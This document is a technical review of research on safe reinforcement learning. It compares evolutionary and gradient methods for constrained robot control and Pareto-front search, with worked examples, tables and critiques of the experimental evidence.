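The experiments covered six Safety Gym tasks, with ten training runs per method. Plain PPO earned high returns through unsafe behaviour. Safety-Oriented Search earned about as much, with costs close to those of PPO with an adjustable penalty. Of the methods compared with Safety-Oriented Search, penalised PPO kept to its cost limit most reliably, but its returns were usually very low, and it often learned to stand still or drive in circles for whole stretches of training. CPO earned more but exceeded its limit. IPO, which adds a penalty that grows steeply as the cost approaches the limit, performed similarly.

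Marchesini and colleagues set the cost limit for the constrained methods to the final cost of Safety-Oriented Search. This makes the returns easier to compare, but it doesn't show how the methods would rank at the benchmark's usual limit of 25. The main paper plots the returns and costs but doesn't tabulate them, so the differences are hard to quantify.

Since PPO never sees the cost, the search must account for the lower cost. PPO does most of the work of learning to reach the goal. The ablations, all on the first Goal task with the Point robot, give some idea of which parts of the search matter:

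- With ordinary noise, the hybrid earned less than plain PPO and had a higher cost.
- The same happened when the sensitivities came from arbitrary states instead of unsafe ones.
- Without the test of decisions, the search chose the copy with the lowest measured cost. It still beat the other methods, but it was less successful than the full version at raising return and lowering cost.

Using unsafe states to scale the noise therefore made a large difference, although the formula doesn't fully explain why. The first two results are hard to reconcile with the claim that plain PPO is the worst case. Copies that scored well by chance may have replaced better policies, or a replacement may have been harder for PPO to improve. The comparison also counts the rollouts used to test the copies, which leaves fewer for PPO.

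The third result is encouraging for selection by measured safety, because most of the benefit remained without the hand-written rules. Because the copies ran in parallel, they added only about 4% to training time, but this depends on a simulator that can run many unsafe robots at once.

### A walking robot and a wheeled one

In *Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marchesini and Amato (2022) tested the scaled noise without the decision rules. The search replaced PPO's policy with a copy that had a lower cost and at least as high a return. They used two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each.

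The first was Doggo's Goal task, in which the robot has to control 12 joints while avoiding obstacles. PPO with an adjustable penalty stayed within its cost limit but didn't learn to walk. The hybrid had about the same returns as CPO and IPO, with much lower costs. Plain PPO had high returns and high costs.

In the other task, a wheeled TurtleBot3 robot used a laser scanner to navigate to random targets in an indoor space without a map. Each collision added to the cost. At every step, the reward was the distance the robot had moved closer to the target. Over a rollout, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the robot takes. A detour around an obstacle therefore doesn't reduce this part of the return if the robot has time to finish, so reward and safety conflict less than in many tasks.

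Plain PPO had higher returns than the hybrid, and also a higher cost, so the conclusion that the hybrid's returns are comparable to those of unconstrained learning slightly overstates the result. The average number of collisions equals the violation probability only if every rollout ends at the first collision.

The experiments support the earlier finding that the decision rules aren't essential. They didn't include a version with ordinary noise, so they can't show whether the scaled noise was essential on these tasks too.

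### A population that ignores the constraint

Evolution can also help a gradient learner by collecting experience for it. In evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL), introduced by Khadka and Tumer in 2018, a population of policies acts in the environment and adds all its experience to a shared store. A gradient learner trains on this experience, and its policy periodically replaces the worst member of the population. The final result is the learner's policy, not a member of the population.

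Hu and colleagues found that this arrangement fails when only the learner accounts for the constraint. Suppose the learner develops a safer policy with a return of 3,000, while the unsafe policies in the population have returns of 5,000. When the safer policy enters the population, selection by return soon removes it. The unsafe policies survive and reproduce, filling the store with unsafe experience from which the learner must learn to act safely.

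The training curves fit this explanation. When the learner used fixed penalty weights of 1, 10 and 100, violations on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, fell quickly at first, then rose again along with the reward between 100,000 and 500,000 steps.

Still, reckless experience can help train a careful policy. The learner here was SAC, a gradient method that can train on other policies' experience. Each stored step includes its safety cost, so SAC can learn that a reckless action had a high safety cost. It learns less about careful actions if hardly any policy takes them. Counting the careful and reckless steps in the stored experience would have tested the explanation more directly.

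The proposed solution, evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL), makes three changes:

1. It orders the population by stochastic ranking, so that selection considers both return and constraint violations.
2. It gives each member of the population its own penalty weight, initially a random number between 0 and 1. The store keeps this weight with every step that the member contributes, and the learner uses it when training on that step.
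3. It keeps the costs of 100 recent rollouts in a constraint buffer. When the learner's policy enters the population, the average of 32 of these costs adjusts the penalty weight in that place. A single unusual rollout therefore has less influence.

The constraint limits the average torque, or turning force, of the robot's motors over a rollout to at most 0.4, on a scale where each motor command ranges from −1 to 1. ECRL ranks policies by the square of the amount above this limit rather than by the probability of a violation. A robot that uses full torque 40% of the time and none otherwise meets the limit exactly. Such a limit may suit energy use or gradual wear, but it would not protect a joint that a single strong movement could break.

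### What ECRL achieved

Hu and colleagues trained five simulated robots for a million steps each. They compared ECRL with plain ERL, versions of ERL with adjustable or fixed penalties, IPO, and RCPO, which uses an adjustable penalty weight.

| Robot | Torque limit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | All methods met it | ECRL similar to RCPO and the penalised ERL versions |
| HalfCheetah | No method met it; ECRL came closest | ECRL competitive |
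| Walker2d | No method met it; ECRL came closest | ECRL competitive |
| Hopper | Only ECRL met it | No clear advantage for ECRL over its ablated versions |
| Swimmer | Only ECRL met it | No clear advantage for ECRL over its ablated versions |

ECRL was the best at limiting torque, but it failed to find a feasible policy for two of the five robots. Each evaluation used five test runs, and it is unclear how many times Hu and colleagues repeated the training.

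On Ant, ERL with a fixed penalty weight of 0.001 earned a clearly higher return than plain ERL. The penalty can hardly explain the gap, because over 1,000 steps that weight takes at most 1 point off a return in the thousands. The gap may come from differences between training runs.

Some of ECRL's advantage may also have come from randomly chosen penalty weights that were larger than its rivals'. Members of its population started with weights averaging 0.5, whereas the learner's adjustable weight started at 0.001. Each update changed the learner's weight by 0.00001 times the excess torque, which can't be more than 0.6. RCPO and its ERL version used the same starting weight and adjustment speed. A million steps on HalfCheetah amount to about 1,000 rollouts, so with one update per rollout, the weight could reach only 0.007, which is too small to matter much. If the updates were that infrequent,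 ECRL applied a much stronger penalty than RCPO or its ERL version.

The ablations suggest that ranking helped too. A version that kept the individual weights and the constraint buffer but selected by return alone did not meet the torque limit on Hopper or Swimmer. Versions that used stochastic ranking with either no penalty or a fixed penalty weight of 0.001 also failed to meet it on those robots. The full method had the lowest violations on four of the five robots, and on Walker2d its return was also far higher than that of the reduced versions.

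Stochastic ranking without a penalty fails because the deployed policy is the learner's own, and the learner is still trained to maximize return. Ranking can fill the store with careful experience, but this helps only if the learner's objective favors careful behavior. ECRL therefore keeps the penalty in learning, and someone has to choose the initial range of weights, their adjustment speed, the size of the buffer and the tolerance of the ranking. Selection alone might be enough if the best-ranked member of the population were deployed instead.

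### Scheduling vehicles without a gradient learner

The successor to ECRL drops the gradient learner. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to driverless vehicles that carry materials around a factory, where new jobs arrive without warning and vehicles sometimes break down. At each decision, the policy chooses a vehicle and a simple rule for assigning it a job, such as the one with the earliest deadline. The aim is to finish all the jobs as soon as possible while keeping their average delay below 50.

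The policy is scored only after the last job, which makes it hard to identify good decisions with a gradient method. The new method, ACERL, uses the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, which needs only a final score. In each of 128 generations, ACERL creates 256 noisy copies of the policy, runs one rollout of each, and updates the central policy based on the copies' ranks.

ACERL trains on eight problem instances, each a different record of jobs and vehicles. An easy instance may take less time to finish than a hard one whatever the policy does, so the method ranks each copy of the policy only against others that ran on the same instance. It uses stochastic ranking, based on finishing time and the squared excess delay.

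The training also concentrates on instances where there seems to be more room for improvement. For each instance, ACERL averages

$$\frac{\text{best return so far} - \text{return in this rollout}}{\text{best return so far} - \text{worst return so far}}$$

over past rollouts and adds a bonus for instances that it has seldom used. Returns of −1,800, −1,900 and −2,000 give an average of 0.5. An instance with a higher total is more likely to come up again. This calculation ignores delays, so an instance on which the policy keeps exceeding the limit gets no extra training for that reason.

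Hu and colleagues trained each method five times and tested it on the original instances and on eight slightly altered ones. The time score in this table is 1 for the fastest method on every instance and 0 for the slowest.

| Method | Time score, altered instances | Within delay limit, original | Within delay limit, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACERL | 0.89 | 100% | 97% |
| MAPPO, a gradient method for several agents | 0.70 | 62% | 65% |
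| RCPOM, a gradient method with an adjustable penalty | 0.71 | 60% | 63% |
| PPO | 0.64 | 58% | 59% |
| Always choose the earliest deadline | 0.48 | 86% | 73% |

Training took about 30 minutes, compared with more than an hour for the gradient methods. If a violation means that a rollout's average delay exceeds the limit, the share of tests within the limit is one minus the violation probability. But ACERL doesn't select on that probability. With one rollout per copy, it can measure only how far that rollout exceeded the limit.

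ACERL was less reliable when conditions changed more. Hu and colleagues altered job arrival times by increasing amounts and tested the policies on 40 further instances. ACERL stayed within the delay limit in 75% to 95% of tests, depending on the set of instances. On the set where its rate was 75%, always sending the nearest vehicle achieved 77%.

In another test, Hu and colleagues left one of the eight original instances out of training. ACERL's average delay on that instance was 54, above the limit, compared with 29.5 when training included it. None of the gradient methods met the limit either, but the earliest-deadline rule did, with a delay of 33.9. The researchers attribute this to large differences between the instances.

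### Where the improvement came from

The ablations for ACERL are particularly informative because they separate the constraint handling from the evolution strategy. They give the share of tests within the delay limit on the slightly altered instances, for three ways of choosing which instances to train on:

| What determines fitness | Adaptive choice | Equal shares | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
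| Stochastic ranking | 97% | 92% | 93% |
| Weighted sum of return and penalty | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Rank by return alone | 93% | 91% | 82% |
| Raw return alone | 82% | 80% | 82% |

Even with raw return as its fitness, the evolution strategy met the limit in at least 80% of tests, compared with 59% for PPO. Most of its advantage over PPO was therefore present before the search considered the constraint. This is probably because finishing all the jobs sooner also tends to reduce delays, so increasing reward here mostly improves safety too.

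Replacing raw returns with ranks helped too, except when the instances were chosen at random. Adding the constraint through stochastic ranking then raised the share from 93% to 97% with adaptive training, and from 91% to 92% with equal shares. With five training runs and eight instances, a gap of five percentage points could come from two of the 40 combinations. The evidence for the evolution strategy is therefore much stronger than the evidence for stochastic ranking, but it comes from a problem with a single score at the end. A robot in Safety Gym gets a reward at every step, which gives gradient methods much more feedback to learn from.

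ACERL also comes with a theoretical result, but this concerns a different fitness. For the analysis, Hu and colleagues replace stochastic ranking with approximately

$$p_f\,F(\theta) - (1-p_f)\,\max(0,\;g(\theta)-\xi),$$

where $F$ is the objective, $g$ is the constrained quantity, $\xi$ is its limit and $p_f$ is the tolerance probability. This is an ordinary penalty. With a tolerance of 0.45, the penalty weight is $0.55/0.45 \approx 1.2$, and its effect depends on the scale of the returns, unlike that of stochastic ranking.

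The theorem guarantees that the search direction stays close to the true gradient of this penalised fitness if the noise is small enough. The permitted noise shrinks as the number of weights grows. ACERL's network has more than 16,000 weights, so if the other constants in the condition equal 1, the noise must be below about 0.00000001, which is far too small to be useful in a search. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the limit.

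### Gradient methods in 2025 and 2026

The robot experiments from 2022 and 2023 compared evolution with gradient methods that were already a few years old. Researchers have since published newer work on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and some of them question the expected-cost limit itself.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive cost limit, such as the usual 25, makes no sense when any violation would be catastrophic, and that it mixes up a safety requirement with a setting of the algorithm. They aim for zero cost instead. Because costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means the violation probability is also zero, so the two safety measures no longer differ.

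CPO can produce overly cautious policies when its limit on expected cost is zero. Suppose a robot can enter a room that contains a reward, and one of its two possible actions inside is unsafe. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. An inexperienced robot sometimes takes the unsafe one, so entering more often raises its expected cost, which CPO's constraint rules out. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in an example of this kind, the chance of entering never rises above its starting value. If that value is 50%, the robot earns at most half the best possible reward, even after it has learned to act safely inside.

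SB-TRPO requires less safety improvement at each step. It computes the largest cost reduction possible within the allowed policy change and requires only a fraction $\beta$ of that reduction. For example, if the cost is 10 and could fall to 6, a $\beta$ of 0.7 requires a cost of at most 7.2. The method then chooses the highest-reward policy change that meets this requirement. With a $\beta$ of 1, it behaves like CPO.

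In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the ideal version converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the highest reward at that cost, if $\beta$ is below 1. The practical version uses approximations. Wagner and colleagues report high safety and strong task performance on Safety-Gymnasium. The designer no longer needs a cost limit or penalty weight but must still choose $\beta$ and the size of the allowed change. If training stops before the cost reaches zero, expected cost again differs from violation probability.

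Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a gradient method to optimise something much closer to violation probability. Each violation reduces the value of the current reward and all later ones. If a step has a safety cost of $c$, they multiply these rewards by

$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, rewards count for 37% of their value after one unsafe step and 14% after two. We can also read $\alpha$ as the probability of surviving the step. If $\lambda$ is very large, the first violation counts as fatal, so the probability of survival is the probability of having had no violation so far.

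Suppose one policy takes a single unsafe step in every rollout, and another takes a hundred unsafe steps in one rollout out of a hundred. Both have the same expected cost, so a limit on expected cost doesn't distinguish them. But with $\lambda = 1$, the first has a 37% probability of surviving a rollout and the second 99%.

Policies with the same survival probability can also have different expected costs. If the second policy spends 1,000 steps in hazards during its one bad rollout instead of 100, its expected cost rises from 1 to 10, but its survival probability stays at 99%. Milosevic and colleagues prove that expected cost can grow without bound while the survival measure stays the same. On Safety-Gymnasium, they found that their method did well on some tasks, while others needed a cumulative cost limit. The distribution of each policy's violations predicted which tasks needed the limit.

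Their constraint measures survival up to a random time, which averages about 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, so late violations have little effect here too. The designer has to choose $\lambda$ and possibly a required survival probability or a fixed survival bonus.

The approach also worked on a harder locomotion task than any in the evolutionary experiments. A simulated humanoid with 90 muscles had to walk within limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of its feet on the ground. One of the new algorithms matched the most realistic gait of a specialised method and reached its best result after 21 million steps, while the specialised method took 90 million.

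Neither paper mentions an evolutionary method in its related work. The evolutionary robot experiments compared against older methods such as CPO, IPO and PPO with an adjustable penalty, and ACERL's results come from factory scheduling. These studies therefore do not test whether evolution has any advantage over current gradient methods on Safety-Gymnasium.

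## Experiments that evolve a whole Pareto front

The methods in the previous experiments each produce one policy, and their settings fix the trade-off between reward and safety before training. A designer who limits the violation probability to 2% has to train again to find out how much reward a 3% limit would allow. Multi-objective evolution instead spreads a population of policies along the Pareto front, so the designer can choose the trade-off after training, and an operator can switch between policies when conditions change.

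### How NSGA-II chooses survivors

The best-known algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. Its predecessors could lose good candidates between generations, and users had to choose a "sharing parameter", the distance below which two candidates count as crowding each other. NSGA-II selects each new generation from parents and children together, so good candidates can survive, and it needs no sharing parameter.

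In an invented example, four parents and their four children have these results:

| Policy | Return | Violation probability | Layer | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.30 | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 80 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 6 | 60 | 0.11 | 2 | not needed |
| 7 | 35 | 0.05 | 2 | not needed |
| 8 | 30 | 0.20 | 3 | not needed |

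One generation goes like this:

1. Sort the policies into layers. Policies 1 to 5 form the first layer because no other policy dominates them. With those set aside, nothing dominates policies 6 and 7, which form the second layer. Policy 8 is left for the third.
2. Fill the next generation layer by layer until a layer doesn't fit. Here there are four places, and the first layer has five members.
3. Within that layer, keep the policies with the largest crowding distance, which measures how isolated a policy is on the front.
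4. To choose a parent, draw two survivors at random. The one from the better layer wins, and a tie goes to the one with the larger crowding distance. Recombine and mutate the winners to produce four children, then return to step 1.

For a policy $i$ with neighbours $i-1$ and $i+1$ along the front, the crowding distance is

$$\frac{|R_{i+1}-R_{i-1}|}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}} + \frac{|p_{i+1}-p_{i-1}|}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}.$$

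Policy 3 lies between policies 2 and 4, so its distance is $40/85 + 0.10/0.30 \approx 0.80$. This is the lowest value in the layer, so the algorithm removes policy 3, which earned a reward of 70 with violations in 10% of rollouts. The two ends of the front get an infinite distance, so this step always keeps them, even though one violates safety in 30% of rollouts and the other hardly moves.

*Evolving Robots on Easy Mode* (2019) used NSGA-II to evolve fast and stable walking for a four-legged robot. According to the paper, the algorithm's crowding mechanism gives a wide range of trade-offs to choose from, but the stretched front makes the two objectives hard to compare separately.

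### Hypervolume

To compare two algorithms, researchers need a single number for a whole front. The usual choice is the hypervolume, the size of the region between the front and a reference point that the researcher chooses. For return and violation probability, this region is an area. If the reference point has a return of 0 and a violation probability of $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $R^*(p)$ is the highest return on the front among policies with a violation probability of at most $p$, then

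$$\text{hypervolume} = \int_0^{p_{\text{ref}}} R^*(p)\,dp.$$

The four survivors in the example are policies 1, 2, 4 and 5. With $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.5$, their hypervolume is a sum of four rectangles:

$$5(0.02) + 40(0.10) + 80(0.18) + 90(0.20) = 36.5.$$

Policy 4 is the only survivor that earns a reasonable return with few violations. How much it adds to the hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point:

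| $p_{\text{ref}}$ | Without policy 4 | With policy 4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 81.5 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 36.5 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 420% |

With a reference point of 1, raising policy 1's return from 90 to 100 would add 7 to the hypervolume, twice what policy 4 contributes, even though policy 1 is the most dangerous of the eight. A search that maximises hypervolume therefore has a built-in preference between reward and safety. Riccio, Dyankov and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Multi-Task Deep Learning*, warn that a carelessly chosen reference point distorts the results. They also divide each score by its maximum to stop one large score from dominating. That doesn't remove the problem in the example, because rescaling an axis multiplies every area in the table by the same factor.

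### Benchmarks without a safety objective

*Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (Hernández and Santana, 2025) is the broadest test of these algorithms on robot control. It compared five multi-objective algorithms, including NSGA-II, with three single-objective ones that maximised an equally weighted sum of the objectives. The tests used five simulated walking and running robots, with two or three objectives each. Each algorithm ran ten times with a population of 50 policies. In the main experiments, each search lasted 25 generations, with five rollouts per policy.

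The table gives the average hypervolume of the final population for four of the algorithms. SPEA2 and SMS-EMOA are multi-objective, while particle swarm optimisation (PSO) maximises the weighted sum. The longer searches also used ten rollouts per policy and a slightly larger network, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Robot and search | PSO | NSGA-II | SPEA2 | SMS-EMOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
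| HalfCheetah, 25 generations | 0.383 | 0.502 | 0.512 | 0.469 |
| HalfCheetah, 100 generations | 0.269 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.617 |
| Hopper, 25 generations | 0.743 | 0.807 | 0.818 | 0.773 |
| Hopper, 100 generations | 0.744 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.907 |

NSGA-II and SPEA2 generally did best, but their lead over the other multi-objective algorithms was not statistically significant on the two-objective tasks. PSO and a genetic algorithm, both optimizing the same weighted sum of the objectives, were among the top three on the simulated humanoid. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, no algorithm scored higher than these two on the weighted sum. A designer who already knows the right trade-off may therefore do better with a single-objective search, since a multi-objective search uses much of its computation on trade-offs the designer doesn't need.

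The objectives were continuous quantities typical of these benchmarks, such as forward speed and energy use, and none was a violation probability. Five rollouts can give a tolerable average of such quantities, but they can only estimate a violation probability in steps of 20 percentage points. The benchmark shows that multi-objective evolution can spread small neural networks along a front, but the result applies to safety only by analogy, and it probably makes the algorithms look better than they would on a safety problem. *GPU-accelerated Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Using Tensorized RVEA* (2024), which runs this kind of search on graphics processors, doesn't test a violation probability either. Its robot tasks trade forward movement against control effort and, in some cases, height.

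Callaghan, Mason and Mannion (2025), in *Extending Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient Learning into the multi-objective domain*, adapted evolutionary reinforcement learning, the earlier pairing of a population with a gradient learner, to multiple objectives. In MO-ERL, their version, the gradient learner improves expected utility, roughly the score a user can expect from the front when the user's preferences aren't known beforehand. The evolutionary part keeps the policies spread out. On simulated control tasks, MO-ERL's largest gains over the baselines were 62.71% in hypervolume and 196.28% in expected utility. A percentage gain in hypervolume means little without the reference point, as the 4% and 420% above show. Neither figure measures violations, so this evidence too applies to safety only by analogy.

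An older study, *Evolving Multi-Objective Neural Network Controllers for Robot Swarms* (Mason and Hauert, 2023), evolved a single network that covers a whole range of trade-offs. Each robot's network received readings from four distance sensors and two weights, one for moving fast and one for staying near the centre of the arena. An evolution strategy tested each candidate with all the weight on speed, all on closeness to the centre, and half on each, then added up the scores. After 20,000 evaluations, robots with all the weight on speed drove in large circles, those with equal weights drove in smaller ones, and those with all the weight on closeness went to the centre and stopped. The same network also controlled larger swarms of five and ten robots without retraining.

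The method usefully lets users change a robot's priorities by adjusting a setting, but it maximises a weighted sum at every setting. Like a fixed penalty, it therefore can't reach policies where the front curves inward. The experiment also had no safety objective. The simple simulator used for training prevented collisions, and the more realistic one used for testing didn't detect them.

### A shutdown hidden in the cost

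Kotecha, Bloor and colleagues (2025), in *MORL4PC*, come closer to safety. They used NSGA-II to evolve the weights of neural networks that control a chemical reactor by setting the temperature of its cooling water. The first objective was to keep the concentration of a chemical near its target. The second was cost, which at each step was

$$\alpha\,(T_c - T)^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{1}(\text{shutdown}),$$

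where $T_c$ and $T$ are the temperatures of the cooling water and the reactor, and the last term is 1 if an emergency shutdown occurs and 0 otherwise.

If each run contains at most one shutdown, the average cost is the heating cost plus the penalty weight $\beta$ times the probability of a shutdown. With $\beta = 100$, a policy with a heating cost of 50 and a 30% chance of a shutdown has the same average cost as one with a heating cost of 80 and no shutdowns. If the two policies control the concentration equally well, neither NSGA-II nor an operator looking at the finished front can distinguish them. Making the shutdown probability a third objective would have removed $\beta$ and shown the difference.

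The study does show that having several policies ready helps. When deposits on the reactor walls gradually reduced heat transfer, switching between policies on the front kept the concentration much closer to its target than a single policy did, at about the same cost. Kotecha and colleagues expect costs to matter more in disruptions severe enough to cause a shutdown, but their test involved only ordinary fouling.

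### Studies with failures on one axis

Other researchers have plotted failure rates directly, mostly without evolution. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) compared two kinds of driving policy by collision rate and time to reach the goal. It traced each front by changing the numbers in the reward function, which amounts to trying one penalty weight after another. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) reports failure rate and reward for SORL, a gradient method. SORL beat its competitors on both measures in some tasks and on one in others.

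*Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) searches for a Pareto front of failure probability against expected cost, up to a maximum failure probability that the user sets. It plans with random samples rather than evolving policies. Its definition of failure is worth copying because it counts both violating safety and not reaching the goal. Under this definition, a robot that stands still has a failure probability of 100%, so it can't occupy the safe end of the front.

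*On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* (2020) used NSGA-II to evolve controllers that trade safety against attraction to targets, objectives close to violation probability and reward. Its purpose was to produce controllers with very different behaviours, in the hope that some would generalise to new situations, rather than to offer a designer a choice of risk levels.

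*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) shows how much a front depends on what happens after a violation. Training ended a rollout at the first collision. The researchers then tested the same controllers under that rule and under one that let a robot continue after a collision, with a large penalty. With recovery allowed, controllers from the cross-entropy method had an exploration score of 20.38, and those from CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, had 19.44. Without recovery, the scores were 11.48 and 13.61, so the order reversed. The paper concludes that its framework can find varied solutions along a front of exploration against safety. But the test compared the same controllers under different rules, so it didn't produce a set of policies with different levels of risk.

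### Lucky policies stay on the front

Selection tends to favour lucky policies, which badly affects multi-objective search. In the example with eight policies, suppose each gets five rollouts, as in Hernández and Santana's main experiments. Policy 1, with a true violation probability of 0.30, has about a 17% chance of recording no violations. It then appears to earn 90 with perfect safety and so dominates the other seven. NSGA-II keeps it, along with its recorded score, until another policy earns more without a recorded violation. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021) identifies the same weakness in algorithms that keep an archive of non-dominated solutions, because noise can easily put the wrong solution in the archive.

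An example from a different field is *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolved the software that surrounds a language model and controls its tools, selecting for how well the resulting system works and how secure it is. The version that scored highest during the search got 35.0 on a combined measure when tested on new tasks, below the starting version's 43.3. The paper attributes this to specialisation in the tasks used for selection. Rerunning the winner on those tasks would not have exposed the specialisation, which is a reason to retest robot policies on new layouts as well.

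One solution is to keep testing the survivors. If NSGA-II reran every survivor five times per generation and averaged all its results, policy 1 would have about 50 rollouts after ten generations, and the chance of seeing no violations would be about two in a hundred million. The retesting doubles the number of rollouts. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) reran all archived policies and rebuilt the archive from the new averages, but used this "corrected archive" only to measure how misleading the original was. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) use repeated evaluation to make the archived policies themselves behave more consistently.

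*Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (Dinot, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that seems to count against retesting. It studies a simple algorithm that evolves strings of $n$ zeros and ones. One objective counts the ones and the other counts the zeros, so the front has one string for each of the $n+1$ possible counts. Without retesting, the algorithm finds the front about as fast as it would without noise, provided that noise affects an evaluation with a probability of at most a suitable constant divided by $n$. If it retests every string in each round, a noise rate growing faster than $\log(n)/n^2$ is enough to make the running time longer than any polynomial in $n$, because with so many evaluations some string is often misread and lost.

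This result has little bearing on safety. In that problem, more ones always mean fewer zeros, so every string is on the true front and a bad candidate cannot get in by luck. For robot policies, a bad candidate getting in by luck is the main danger. The theorem also concerns new evaluations that replace the old ones, whereas averages become more accurate over time. The theorem is a good reason to pool a policy's results instead of judging it by its latest rollouts alone.

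### Policies that nobody would deploy

Much of a front can be useless, and the crowding distance helps keep the least useful policies. Deb and colleagues' own remedy is feasible-first ranking that compares two feasible candidates by dominance instead of return. In the example, limiting the violation probability to 0.12 removes policy 1 and lets policy 3 survive with policies 2, 4 and 5. Adding a minimum return of 20 would also remove the idle policy 5.

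Recent work on language-model agents uses similar filters. An agent that refuses every request is like a robot that stands still. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) removes such refusals by setting minimum scores for usefulness and related qualities before it looks for a Pareto front. *MOAE* (2026) sets no limit during its search but deploys an evolved policy only if its measured task performance and safety at least match the original's. These rules require hand-set thresholds or a trusted starting policy, but a minimum level of usefulness is easier to explain than a penalty weight.

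*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ignoring the safety limit during the search and deleting the unsafe policies at the end doesn't work in general. Suppose the objectives are speed and energy use, and a reckless policy is faster and uses less energy than a careful one. The search discards the careful policy because the reckless one dominates it, so deleting the reckless policy later leaves neither.

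The problem disappears if violation probability is itself an objective, because a policy can then dominate a safe one only if its violation probability is equal or lower, which makes it safe as well. If comparisons are exact, unsafe policies therefore cannot dominate any policy on the safe part of the front. This is a strong argument for making violation probability a separate objective, as long as the search can measure it accurately and the population is large enough to cover the safe part of the front.

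### Larger networks

The networks in these experiments are tiny. Hernández and Santana's smaller network had three hidden layers of four units each. With HalfCheetah's usual 17 inputs and six outputs, it would have 142 parameters. The graphics-processor study from 2024 used a single hidden layer of 16 units. A genetic algorithm with one objective has evolved networks with millions of parameters, but a Pareto front requires many good networks instead of one.

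The MOME algorithm divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps a small Pareto front in each. According to *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024), it is poorly suited to networks with many weights because random mutations make slow progress in a large search space. *Improving the Data Efficiency of Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity through Gradient Assistance* (2023) replaces some of MOME's mutations with policy-gradient steps, one kind for each objective. In *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, Colas, Madhavan and colleagues (2020) kept to black-box search and used an evolution strategy to direct the mutations. Their method helped a simulated robot recover from damage in a task where the version with ordinary mutations failed.

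Another hybrid uses gradients for nearly all the learning. In *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, Xu, Tian and colleagues used a gradient method to train a population of policies, each for a particular weighting of the objectives. A model predicted how much each policy would improve under each weighting, and the algorithm selected the policy-weighting pairs predicted to give the best front. According to the 2023 survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, this gave a larger hypervolume and a denser front than MOEA/D, a purely evolutionary algorithm, on a set of simulated robots.

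For safety, the hybrids bring back the noisy gradient of the violation probability, which selection had avoided.

### Gradient methods with several objectives

By 2025, gradient methods could also produce a range of trade-offs under a safety limit. Kim, Hong and colleagues introduced one such method, CoMOGA, in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They train a single network that takes the user's preferences as an input, as the swarm controller does. CoMOGA is designed for objectives whose gradients conflict. If one objective's gradient is $(3, 0)$ and another's is $(-1, 1)$, their sum is $(2, 1)$, and a small step in that direction improves the first objective but worsens the second. A small step along $(0.5, 1)$ improves both.

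CoMOGA looks for the smallest change to the policy that improves every objective by an amount proportional to its preference while keeping each safety cost within its limit. If the policy is over a limit, the update ignores the objectives and only reduces the cost. In four Safety-Gymnasium goal tasks, with one or two robots each, CoMOGA met all the limits and had the largest hypervolume of the five methods tested. Two of the others broke a limit in at least one task. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) presents a different method that also switches between improving the objectives and repairing a broken constraint, but aims for one balanced policy instead of a range.

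Both methods limit expected cost, not the probability of a violation, and neither treats safety as an objective in the front. In CoMOGA's single-robot tasks, the front shows the trade-off between goals reached and energy used at a single safety limit. To find out how much reward policies could earn under a looser or stricter limit, the designer has to train again, which evolving a front was meant to avoid. Kim, Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that their front may be narrow, because the method never accepts a step that makes any objective worse.

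Gradient methods have been tested with an explicit safety limit on robots among obstacles, but the evolutionary benchmarks include no such test. A direct comparison would be easy to arrange, because CoMOGA's tests without safety limits include all five of the robots that Hernández and Santana used. Those tests compared CoMOGA only with gradient methods, while Hernández and Santana compared only evolutionary methods.

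## Evolving the penalty instead of the policy, and scores that search exploits

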